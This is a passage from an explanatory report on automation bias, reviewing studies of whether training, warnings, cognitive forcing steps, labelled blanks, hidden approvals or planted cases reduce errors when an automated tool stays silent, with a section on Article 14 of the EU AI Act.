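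The true ratio is probably somewhat higher. Everyone in the DNA group had been convicted, and silence makes conviction more likely, so the figures leave out innocent people who testified and were acquitted. Among defendants with criminal records, the pattern reverses, since 91% of those cleared by DNA had stayed silent, compared with 55% in a broader sample. The same bias affects that comparison, but it still shows how common silence can be among innocent people.

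Blanks from the invented endorsing tool have a ratio of 4.5, which makes them much stronger evidence than that, so reviewers told to draw nothing from them would have a better excuse for ignoring the instruction than most jurors have. The courts' rule exists to protect a right, so judges would give the instruction even if silence were strong evidence of guilt. An agency that wants the same protection for applicants could openly adopt such a rule, but it shouldn't present the rule to staff as a fact about the software.

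Unlike a court, an agency can also find out why its tool goes silent. It can state the criteria for leaving a file blank, count how many blanks result from each one, and have officers decide a random sample of blank files with the triage result hidden. If most of those files are sound, the training can include the proportion. A judge can't give jurors a comparable figure, because nobody knows how many silent defendants are innocent.

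## Does training about automation bias reduce the errors that silence causes?

In the closest test so far, a lesson on automation bias made students less likely to follow wrong instructions from an automated aid, but it had no detectable effect on how many problems they missed when the aid gave no warning. The training studies below are evidence about what a lesson can change in general, but none involves a missing approval, so they don't test the mistake that visa officers and grant reviewers are likely to make.

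### Six events without an announcement

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge moved into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map.

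Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka counted any response as noticing, even pressing the wrong button, so a miss means the student did not react at all.

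Students with the aid still did better overall. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, they gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it. They lost about two by missing events the aid didn't announce and about four by following its wrong instructions, which left them about five correct responses ahead. A lesson that made students ignore the aid could prevent the six extra errors but also lose the 11 correct responses.

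Students who had the aid already underestimated it, believing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still missed more than ten times as many of the unannounced events as students without the aid, so they probably did not need to distrust it more. Medical students who read that prescribing alerts were sometimes wrong, and that they should always double-check, also missed most of the errors that triggered no alert.

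Students who agreed that the aid allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to make more omission errors (missed unannounced events). So did students who thought the aid made them more accurate. Both correlations were moderate, at 0.44.

In the table of correlations, students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors, although Skitka's discussion describes the opposite relationship. Even if the table is right, distrust may not have made anyone more vigilant. Students could learn that the aid had missed an event only by noticing the event themselves, so the most vigilant students would have counted the most failures anyway.

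### Three kinds of training

Skitka then tested training on 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone and 96 in pairs. All of them learned that the aid was quite reliable but might fail to announce an event or might give a wrong instruction. Some were told that they could check its instructions against the gauges and the map, and others that they must. The rest were also told that they must check every instruction, and they learned what omission and commission errors are and that people tend to rely too much on automated aids.

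Explaining the two errors to students reduced commission errors. Students who were given the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 among those told only that they must check and 3.84 among those told that they could check. Students made an average of 1.85 omission errors out of six, and neither the training nor anything else Skitka varied had a significant effect on that number.

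The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect on omissions. About 32 crews received each kind of training (a student flying alone counts as a crew), and the number of omissions varied a lot between crews. If the explanation had prevented half of the omission errors, the study would have had roughly an even chance of detecting the effect. The difference between 2.59 and 3.31 is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it isn't certain that explaining the errors works better than a plain order to check. The evidence for a difference between 2.59 and 3.84 is much stronger.

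Skitka also did not report a test of whether the lesson reduced commission errors more than omission errors. A significant result for one and not the other does not prove that the effects differ. But the pattern is plausible, because the warning about mammography software also helped with wrong marks but did not clearly help with missing ones.

Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. The word had no significant effect on either kind of error. This is unsurprising for omissions, since the word appeared only when the aid displayed an instruction.

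A second person made no significant difference either, which is harder to understand. If one student misses 31% of unannounced events, two students watching independently should both miss only about 10%. The co-pilots were solving multiplication problems while they watched, which may have kept them from noticing much. Skitka also cites research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people who had to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. An office that assigns two reviewers to each file may get less protection than it expects, particularly if both treat the tool as a third reviewer.

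### Why a lesson might help with messages but not with silence

A message prompts people to use what they have learned. When the aid displays an instruction to reset the gauges, a student who remembers the lesson can check the gauges and see within a second or two whether the instruction is right. When the aid doesn't announce an event, the student has no such prompt. To catch the event, the student has to keep checking the gauges and the map for the whole flight while steering, and the lesson does not increase the amount of attention the student has for this.

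The aid also makes watching the gauges seem less worthwhile. Because it announces 94 events out of 100, a student who stops watching will miss very few, whereas a student without an aid would soon miss several. To follow the lesson, students must keep checking the gauges even though they will almost never catch an event the aid missed, and the checking competes with a joystick task that needs their attention every second.

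There is some reason to hope that training would work better for a visa officer with a missing approval than it did in the simulator. A blank approval column appears on the screen beside a file that the officer has to open anyway, which makes it more like a message than an unannounced event. The officer therefore has a moment to remember the training, and could follow a rule such as "if there is no approval, assess the file as if the column did not exist".

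But the officer did notice the blank and may have drawn too strong a conclusion from it. No one in the simulator received training about that kind of error. A standard course on automation bias might even make the officer more suspicious, because it teaches people to look for problems where a tool is silent.

### A contradiction in the record

In a 1998 conference abstract, the same researchers reported the opposite result, that training about automation bias reduced omission errors in students. But in the abstract of the journal article, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick state that it reduced commission errors and not omission errors. The NASA report gives the same result as the journal article.

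The 1998 abstract and the NASA report almost certainly cover the same experiment. Both describe students who worked alone or in crews, a change to the display, explicit training to verify the automation, and a parallel study of professional pilots.

The later account, in the NASA report, is more credible because it gives the average number of commission errors for each kind of training and repeats in its discussion that omission errors did not change. The simplest explanation is that somebody wrote "omission" for "commission" in the 1998 abstract, though the abstract could also reflect an early analysis that the group later corrected. The discrepancy matters because the 1998 abstract, if correct, would be the best evidence that a short lesson reduces the errors that silence causes.

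The conference abstract reports no benefit from training for the pilots. Their performance on a control flight and the importance of the event best predicted how well they handled the automation's failures. If pilots handle important events better, as seems likely, laboratory tasks with nothing at stake may exaggerate how much professionals miss.

### Pilots who felt accountable

Although students who handed responsibility to the aid made more errors, varying how accountable professional pilots were for their performance had no significant effect. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this with pilots of highly automated aircraft, using simulated flights that gave them opportunities to make both omission and commission errors.

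The researchers then reexamined the data and found that some pilots felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation regardless of the experiment. Mosier and colleagues report that these pilots were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had also tried accountability as a remedy in two groups of people, and their results also concerned people who perceived themselves as accountable.

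The difference between feeling accountable and being held accountable matters when designing training. A conscientious pilot will probably both feel accountable and check the instruments, without one causing the other. The researchers' attempt to impose accountability is the fairer test of what an employer could do, and it failed. That may be because airline pilots already risk their licences and sometimes their lives when they make mistakes, so an experimenter could add little. Office workers might respond more, but these studies cannot show that.

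An agency would also have to decide what its officers are accountable for. If visa officers expect blame mainly for lenient decisions that go wrong, as bail judges may, more accountability could make them treat a missing approval as a reason to refuse. The agency would need to hold them equally accountable for refusing sound applications, but those mistakes rarely come to light.

The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. They were explaining how they had made their decisions, and presumably believed what they said. After training, a reviewer could just as sincerely report now reading every unmarked file in full, so such reports are poor evidence that the training worked.

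### Practice with a tool that fails

A trainer can let trainees experience an aid's failures instead of describing them. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, 24 people ran a simulated process-control system, like one an operator might supervise in a chemical plant. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended how to handle them. During training, some participants saw the aid fail on rare occasions.

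The researchers recorded how much information each person looked up to verify the aid's recommendations and treated too little checking as complacency. Participants who had encountered failures in training were significantly less complacent, though they still did not check everything they should have. When the aid later gave a false recommendation, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

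The training was shown to improve checking. Better checking should lead to fewer commission errors, but 24 people are too few to measure that well. The result is still encouraging because the training changed what people did, not only what they could repeat in a quiz. The debiasing games also seem to have changed what people did, and practice with feedback in those games worked better than a video.

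The researchers measured how people checked recommendations on the screen, so this is evidence about wrong advice rather than silence. A person could learn from such practice to double-check every recommendation and still be just as relaxed when the aid displays nothing. To prepare people for silence, a trainer would have to include exercises in which the aid fails to give a warning it should have given.

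The trainer would then have to point out the errors that silence causes. When a trainee follows a false recommendation, something usually goes wrong and the trainee finds out. But when the aid fails to warn and the trainee doesn't notice, the session continues. Without feedback, the trainees who most need the lesson come away thinking that the aid worked perfectly. This may be why people learn so little about these errors from ordinary experience, and why the finding that clinicians who had used decision-support tools missed fewer treatments after an AI deferred deserves little weight.

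Practice for a visa officer would have to be different again. The officer could decide a set of unapproved files, in roughly the mix that officers receive at work, and see the correct decision after each one. An officer who refused sound files because they lacked an approval would discover the mistake within an afternoon. A course on automation bias would naturally use files chosen for their hidden faults, but those would teach officers to treat a missing approval as a sign of a fault.

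### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Some professionals now get far more training than the few minutes in these experiments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

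The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older version of the chatbot, alongside their usual sources. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Participants who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. They also scored about 18 points lower on their leading diagnosis. The trial's registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), was to give points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that support or count against each one, and for sensible next steps.

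The flawed advice probably lowered scores by more than 14 points on the cases that contained it, because the averages also include three cases without deliberate errors. If the physicians did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered their scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three.

The trial can't show whether the course worked, because every physician in it had taken the course. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial does show that physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, which is a warning to any hospital that plans to rely on a course alone.

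The 14 points may also not all be automation bias. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. If these physicians would have scored 75% by themselves, good recommendations raised their scores by about ten points and flawed ones did hardly any harm. If they would have scored 85%, good recommendations added nothing and flawed ones caused the whole gap.

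Anyone who takes advice from a usually reliable source will do worse when the source is wrong. This is bias only if the person trusts the advice more than its record justifies. A physician who had seen ChatGPT do well on a hundred cases could sensibly have followed it on some of these six and lost points through bad luck. The trial can't distinguish this physician from one who accepted the recommendations without thinking.

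The trial provides no evidence on whether training reduces errors caused by silence. The AI's errors in the trial were recommendations that the physicians could read and challenge. A flawed recommendation may also leave out the correct diagnosis, and a physician might take that omission as a sign that the AI had ruled it out, but the researchers did not measure this separately.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) later tested 72 physicians who had also had AI training. This time, all received deliberate errors in three of six cases. Those who saw on-screen accuracy ratings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. Training had therefore left room for improvement, though again the trial included no untrained physicians.

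Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, did measure how people performed before they saw any AI output. They gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then asked them to rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change.

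Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had influenced them, but not whether it had made them more accurate. An instruction to "be aware of the AI's influence" would not have helped the 26, who were already aware of it. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such lectures with practice and a teacher-led discussion. That may be good advice, but their study had no comparison group, so they could not show that the lecture prevented any errors.

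### Warnings that made a difference

The most encouraging results come from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In three experiments, people played clinicians deciding whether tissue samples showed a fictional disease. Each sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the answer depended on which colour was more common. Participants first had to show in a practice round that they could classify the samples correctly.

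They then classified 60 samples with a simulated AI's recommendation above each one. The AI was wrong about ten of them, always those with one mix of colours, such as 40% dark cells and 60% light. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI. The table gives the share of samples with this mix that participants got wrong.

| Participants and message | With the AI's wrong advice | After the AI was off |
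|---|---|---|
| 175 students: no information about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 175 students: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 175 students: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 198 people online: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 198 people online: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 243 people online: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 243 people online: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 243 people online: general warning, never had the AI's help | 4% | 6% |

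(The figures for the 198 people are averages of two versions of the task.)

The students who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than those who read nothing about accuracy. The difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples, when the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more. Students who read that 80% were correct did not differ significantly from the uninformed group. Vicente and Matute conclude that designers should emphasise the risk of error. This is sensible advice, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the advantage of the negative wording is unproven.

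The general warning was that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased or make wrong recommendations. In the experiment with 198 people, those who read it made just over half as many errors as those who did not. In the experiment with 243 people, the same warning had no significant effect while the AI was on. It's not clear why, since both experiments used the same task and the later one differed mainly in including messages about whether the AI was on or off. Together, the results suggest that a one-paragraph warning can help somewhat but not dependably.

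In the experiment with 243 people, warned participants who had the AI's advice still got 32% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 4% for people who had no advice. If the warnings helped at all, they removed only a small part of the harm. But they did not seem to make people reject good advice, since warned and unwarned participants made about the same number of errors on the remaining samples.

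Knowing the AI's error rate did not protect people much. The students who were told nothing about its accuracy later estimated that 22% of the recommendations had been wrong, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than either informed group's estimate. Yet they had followed the wrong recommendations most often. Similarly, doubting the aid did not lead the students in the flight simulator to watch the gauges.

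These experiments also made a warning easy to act on, because anyone who doubted the AI could look at the picture and see which colour was more common. A reviewer who doubts a tool's assessment of a grant application may need an hour to form their own, and may still be wrong.

### After the AI was off

The AI gave no verdict on the last 25 samples, which is a form of silence. Participants knew that it was off, so its silence carried no information about a sample. But in the experiment with 243 people, unwarned participants who had previously had its help misclassified 24% of the critical samples, compared with 6% for those who had never had its help.

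They had probably learned the AI's mistaken rule and kept applying it, rather than reading meaning into the silence. An officer could pick up a tool's rules in the same way. After seeing hundreds of automatic approvals, the officer might form an idea of what an approvable file looks like and judge the unapproved files against it. If the tool approves mainly people who have travelled before, a first-time traveller could begin to look risky. Teaching officers that a missing approval means nothing would not correct this, because the mistake no longer depends on the missing approval.

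The warning may have reduced this after-effect. In the same experiment, warned participants misclassified 15% of the critical samples once the AI was off. Vicente and Matute interpret this as protection because the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never had the AI's help, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other in that phase. The experiment with 198 people provides better support, since warned participants made fewer errors across the whole task. After the AI was off, their error rate was 14%, compared with 28% for unwarned participants.

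Some of the last 25 samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no correct answer. In the experiment with 243 people, those who had used the AI leaned towards its mistaken rule on these samples more than those who hadn't. In the other two experiments, the warnings made no significant difference to how people classified these ambiguous samples. This is discouraging for offices where a tool approves the clear cases and leaves the unclear ones to people.

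The table below lists the studies by what people learned and which errors the researchers measured. Only the research on flight-simulator training measured how many problems people missed because an aid was silent.

| Study | Training or warning | Error measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, 144 students | Order to check every instruction | Following wrong instructions | No significant reduction |
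| Skitka, 144 students | Explanation of omission and commission errors | Following wrong instructions | Fell to 2.59 of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training |
| Skitka, 144 students | Both of the above | Missing unannounced events (silent alarm) | No significant effect |
| Mosier and colleagues, pilots | Imposed accountability | Omission and commission errors | No significant effect |
| Process-control experiment (2008), 24 people | Practice with rare failures | Too little checking of advice | Fell |
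| Trial of AI-trained physicians, 44 people | 20-hour course for everyone | Worse diagnoses after wrong advice | 14 points lower; effect of the course unknown |
| Hayden and colleagues, 185 students | Lecture and practice for everyone | Worse diagnoses after using a chatbot | 26 worsened, 65 improved; effect of the lecture unknown |
| Vicente and Matute, 175 students | "20% wrong" | Following wrong advice | Fell |
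| Vicente and Matute, 175 students | "80% correct" | Following wrong advice | No significant reduction |
| Vicente and Matute, 198 people | General warning | Following wrong advice, and repeating the error once the AI was off | Fell |
| Vicente and Matute, 243 people | General warning | Following wrong advice | No significant reduction |
| Vicente and Matute, 243 people | General warning | Repeating the AI's error once it was off | 15%, against 24% without a warning; not significant |

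## Do changes to the tool or the workflow do more than training?

Changes to the tool or the workflow may do more than training, but most of the evidence is about wrong advice rather than silence. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical studies in which procedures that made doctors stop and think during a diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching them about bias did. None of the studies of silence described so far compares such changes with training.

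Training relies on people remembering it when they need it, which may be why it failed to prevent missed events in the flight simulator. Redesigning the tool or workflow avoids that problem, but each change affects only one step of a review, and some of those steps hardly exist when the tool gives no verdict.

### Deciding before the AI's output appears

If officers record a judgement before they learn whether the tool approved a file, a missing approval can't influence that judgement. They may still change it afterwards, but the change leaves a record. If a department found that officers often switched from "approve" to "refuse" after seeing that an approval was missing, and rarely the other way, it would have good evidence that missing approvals were influencing them.

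In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied whether people saw an AI's suggestion before or after giving their first answer. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin conditions. Everyone saw 12 images, and the AI was usually wrong about two or three of them. Some participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise their answer. The others saw the suggestion immediately, answered, and then reconsidered with the suggestion hidden.

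The order made no significant difference to the accuracy of final answers. The margin of error was about two percentage points for the public but about seven for physicians, so the order could still matter somewhat for physicians.

Seeing the AI's suggestion first seemed to make people more deferential. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they misjudged every image that the AI got wrong. When the AI's suggestion came first, the share of deferential people rose by an average of 8 percentage points among the public, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group that also saw explanations written by a language model. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the university's account of the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to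 AI errors.

The finding about physicians is less solid than that suggests. Each of the eight combinations of order and explanation had about 19 physicians, so a 19-point rise is about four people. The measure is also crude. Without AI, physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so roughly three quarters would have counted as deferential even if they had ignored the AI.

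These experiments don't test silence, because the AI always gave a suggestion. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians read the patient's case before any AI output appeared, and they still missed more treatments when the AI deferred than when they worked alone. Reading the case first is therefore probably not enough, though writing down a decision first might be.

Recording a judgement takes extra time on every file, and it doesn't help if the file's arrival already reveals the answer, as it can for Canadian officers who assess visitors' eligibility.

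### Making people think before they accept an answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. In a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

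In the ordinary versions, the suggestion appeared immediately. The forcing versions made people click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
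| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing led people to follow a quarter fewer wrong suggestions, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they did far better with no AI at all. Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy, so it must have lowered accuracy on meals where the AI was right, from 72% to 67% by a rough calculation from these figures. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so giving an answer first was not clearly better than waiting 30 seconds.

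Participants rated the versions with forcing as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but not significantly. People who enjoy demanding mental work seemed to benefit more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of meals for which they chose both the right ingredient and the right replacement from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. But the two groups improved about equally at choosing the ingredient alone, so the gap between them may be smaller than it first appears.

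A later experiment suggests that the choice of forcing step matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Questions about the assumptions behind the plan reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load. Questions about what would happen if a step changed worked less well, and asking both kinds may have been worse than asking one. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a department that let staff choose their preferred prompt could end up with the less effective one.

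These results don't establish that forcing works better than a warning. Vicente and Matute's warnings had mixed results, and the tasks are too different to rank the two approaches.

Neither forcing experiment included silence, and the method is hard to apply to it. A forcing step interrupts someone who is about to accept an answer, but when an alarm stays silent, there is no answer to accept. The software would have to interrupt the reviewer on every unmarked scan, and most scans are usually unmarked. When the missing signal is an approval, a better time to interrupt is just before the officer refuses an application. The software could require the officer to name the requirement that the application fails and the document that shows it. This would add no work to approvals, but a suspicious officer might easily find a requirement to name.

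A tool can also point out where people need to think without telling them what to conclude. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players, from amateurs to masters. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at critical moments. In others it only flagged those moments, and in the rest it gave no help. Revealed moves gave players the largest immediate benefit, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves without AI input. After a flag, they played later moves better. For expert players, flags provided more than 70% of the benefit of revealed moves.

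This is useful because it measures how people perform while an AI is silent, which few design experiments do. But part of the problem may be specific to chess. A player who has just made the AI's move may be in a position they didn't plan for and don't fully understand, whereas a visa officer's next file doesn't depend on the last one.

### Giving a reason for the blank

A tool could display "not examined", "out of scope" or "examined, no view" instead of leaving a blank. Suppose the invented endorsing tool examines a random half of 1,000 applications. It leaves 635 unmarked, and 15% of these are unsound. Labels would let reviewers separate the 500 it never examined, of which 10% are unsound (the same as in the whole pile), from the 135 it examined but did not approve, of which 33% are unsound.

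The labels would therefore remove undeserved suspicion from 500 applications, but give reviewers more reason to suspect the remaining 135. That makes them a good way to improve accuracy, though they would do little to persuade reviewers that every blank is harmless.

The most encouraging evidence for such labels comes from prescribing. Medical students found more than twice as many errors when they knew that no software was checking as when a checker that seemed to be working gave no alert. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* also found that accuracy rose slightly when people were told that the AI had deferred. But in the experiment with "TRUE" stamps, people still rated unstamped headlines lower after reading that nobody had checked them. They read this only once, at the start, so a label on each headline might have worked better.

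No trial seems to have compared a blank with several stated reasons. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that people interpret an abstention through the reason they are given for it, but the researchers tested only one reason. There is also little research on how software could produce such reasons. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), a machine-learning paper, identifies just one earlier work that combines explanations with systems that can decline to answer.

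Some reasons for abstaining are easier to give than others. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a system can simply report that a case is unlike the data it learned from. An ambiguous case needs a fuller explanation, although a system that has learned when to abstain can sometimes identify the features that led it to do so.

Labels have drawbacks too. Canada would have to reveal some of the visitor-visa triage rules it now keeps from officers. Users may also dislike the messages. Wolczynski and colleagues cite studies in which people were frustrated when an AI refused to answer on safety grounds.

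### Hiding some approvals at random

Hiding some of a tool's approvals at random lowers the likelihood ratio of a blank, but it also discards useful information. The table shows the effect for the endorsing tool, which leaves 270 of 1,000 applications unmarked when it hides nothing. The last column assumes that reviewers have time to read closely only 270 unmarked applications, chosen at random.

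| Approvals hidden | Unmarked applications | Chance of a fault if unmarked | Unsound applications among the 270 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 33% | 90 |
| 10% | 343 | 27% | 72 |
| 25% | 453 | 20% | 55 |
| 50% | 635 | 15% | 40 |

With a tenth of the approvals hidden, reviewers reach a fifth fewer unsound applications in the same time. They would need 27% more time to read every unmarked application. Hiding the approvals lowers the chance that an unmarked application is unsound by only seven percentage points.

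That is a poor trade-off, and it may not even make reviewers less suspicious. Hiding approvals means a blank deserves less weight, but reviewers will give it less only if they know about the policy and believe it. None of the experiments described so far tests an announced policy of this kind. Wolczynski and colleagues withheld advice at random, but they told participants that the AI was giving advice selectively. Randomly hiding an alarm's warnings would be reckless, because some of them would be about real problems.

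### Hiding the tool, or planting known cases

A department can test whether a missing approval influences officers by hiding all signs of the tool's sorting on a random share of files. If officers refuse unapproved files more often when they can see that the approval is missing than when they can't, the difference is the effect of seeing that it is missing.

The files with hidden marks must include some that the tool would have approved, because otherwise officers will realise that none of them has an approval. With the endorsing tool, these would make up 73% of the batch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 20% to 30%, the department would need about 290 unapproved files with the marks visible and 290 with them hidden. The hidden batch would therefore contain almost 1,100 files, and officers would have to read about 800 that the tool could have approved automatically.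 A large department could probably do that as an occasional check.

Courts have run similar trials, though not with a silent tool. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) describe a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw the risk assessment only in even-numbered cases. They argue that this design can mislead, because a judge who sees the assessment in only half the cases may give it less weight than one who always sees it.

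In Raji and Liu's simplest model, a judge follows the tool only after seeing it in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the judge the tool in half of cases will find no effect, even though the tool would sway the judge if the court used it in every case. This argument rests on formal models and a simulation with the Dane County data, so nobody knows how large the problem is in practice. A department could measure this by hiding the marks on 10% of files for some officers and 50% for others.

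Planted cases would also give reviewers feedback on cases the tool leaves unmarked, which they rarely get. A hospital could add old scans with known cancers that the software had left unmarked, then tell radiologists which ones they had missed. The invented alarm leaves 830 applications unmarked, of which 20 are unsound. Planting another 20 unsound applications would double the number a careful reviewer could find, making it more worthwhile to keep looking.

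Officers who are too suspicious of missing approvals instead need sound files without an approval. After deciding each one, they would learn whether they had refused an application that deserved to succeed. This requires cases with a known answer. A hospital can use later diagnoses, but an immigration department might have to rely on the agreement of several experienced officers who had not seen the tool's output.

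Planted cases take up reviewers' time, and someone has to remove them before they affect a real patient or applicant. They are also better for assessing a team than an individual, because a reviewer who misses half of planted faults in the long run could easily miss from 6 to 14 in a batch of 20.

None of the studies described so far planted cases in reviewers' everyday work. The process-control experiment comes closest, but participants encountered the failures only in training, and the researchers measured how participants checked advice on the screen.

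### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on making people aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output automatically or too much. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, including some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. It requires the companies that develop them to make it possible for human overseers to remain aware of this tendency.

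The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes to this requirement. The amendments did affect when it applies, and it does not yet bind anyone. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules, including Article 14, will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

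Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They worry that providers will only tell overseers that automation bias exists, and argue that the law should be read as requiring measures that reduce it.

The evidence supports changing the tool or the workflow, because people can know about a risk and take it anyway. Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. McNeill admitted that this was "not a recommended use". In the flight simulator, the lesson on omission errors did not detectably reduce them.

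Article 14 is also an awkward fit for silence. Its awareness requirement is about relying too much on a system's output, but an officer who refuses an application the system hasn't approved may be reacting to a lack of output. The article also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, which would cover this mistake better if a court accepted that a blank is an output.

Besides awareness, the article calls for suitable interface tools and, where feasible, oversight measures built into the system. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Adding a second person did not significantly reduce errors in the flight simulator, but those pairs worked together, and separate checks may work better.

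Laux and Ruschemeier also note that the awareness requirement applies to providers, although the organisations that use the systems control the workload and much of the training. Article 26 gives those organisations a broader duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Laux and Ruschemeier think this should include awareness of automation bias, but expect it to be hard to enforce because a single decision rarely proves bias. A comparison of files with and without the tool's marks would be much better evidence than a certificate of training.

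### Why training is still worth keeping

Most of these design changes need some training to work. "Out of scope" means little to a reviewer who doesn't know the tool's scope, and hiding approvals at random can't reassure officers who have never heard of the policy. Feedback on planted cases is itself a form of training.

Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, and recommend qualification standards for users alongside better design. One of their examples is Tesla's recall of two million vehicles in December 2023, which addressed concerns about driver inattention with a software update that added more prominent alerts and extra checks. Drivers got no training, only a written summary that they could ignore. By April 2024, US regulators had opened an investigation that covered the update. This doesn't show that training would have helped, but it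 is a reason not to assume that redesign alone is enough.

Qazi and colleagues' trial comes closest to testing training and a tool change together. On-screen accuracy ratings helped physicians who already had AI training, but the trial can't show whether the ratings would have worked as well without the training.

The most useful lesson about silence would probably be short and specific to the tool. It would cover why the tool leaves cases blank and how many of those cases are sound. A department can't teach that figure until it has measured it, so the test with hidden marks should come before the course.
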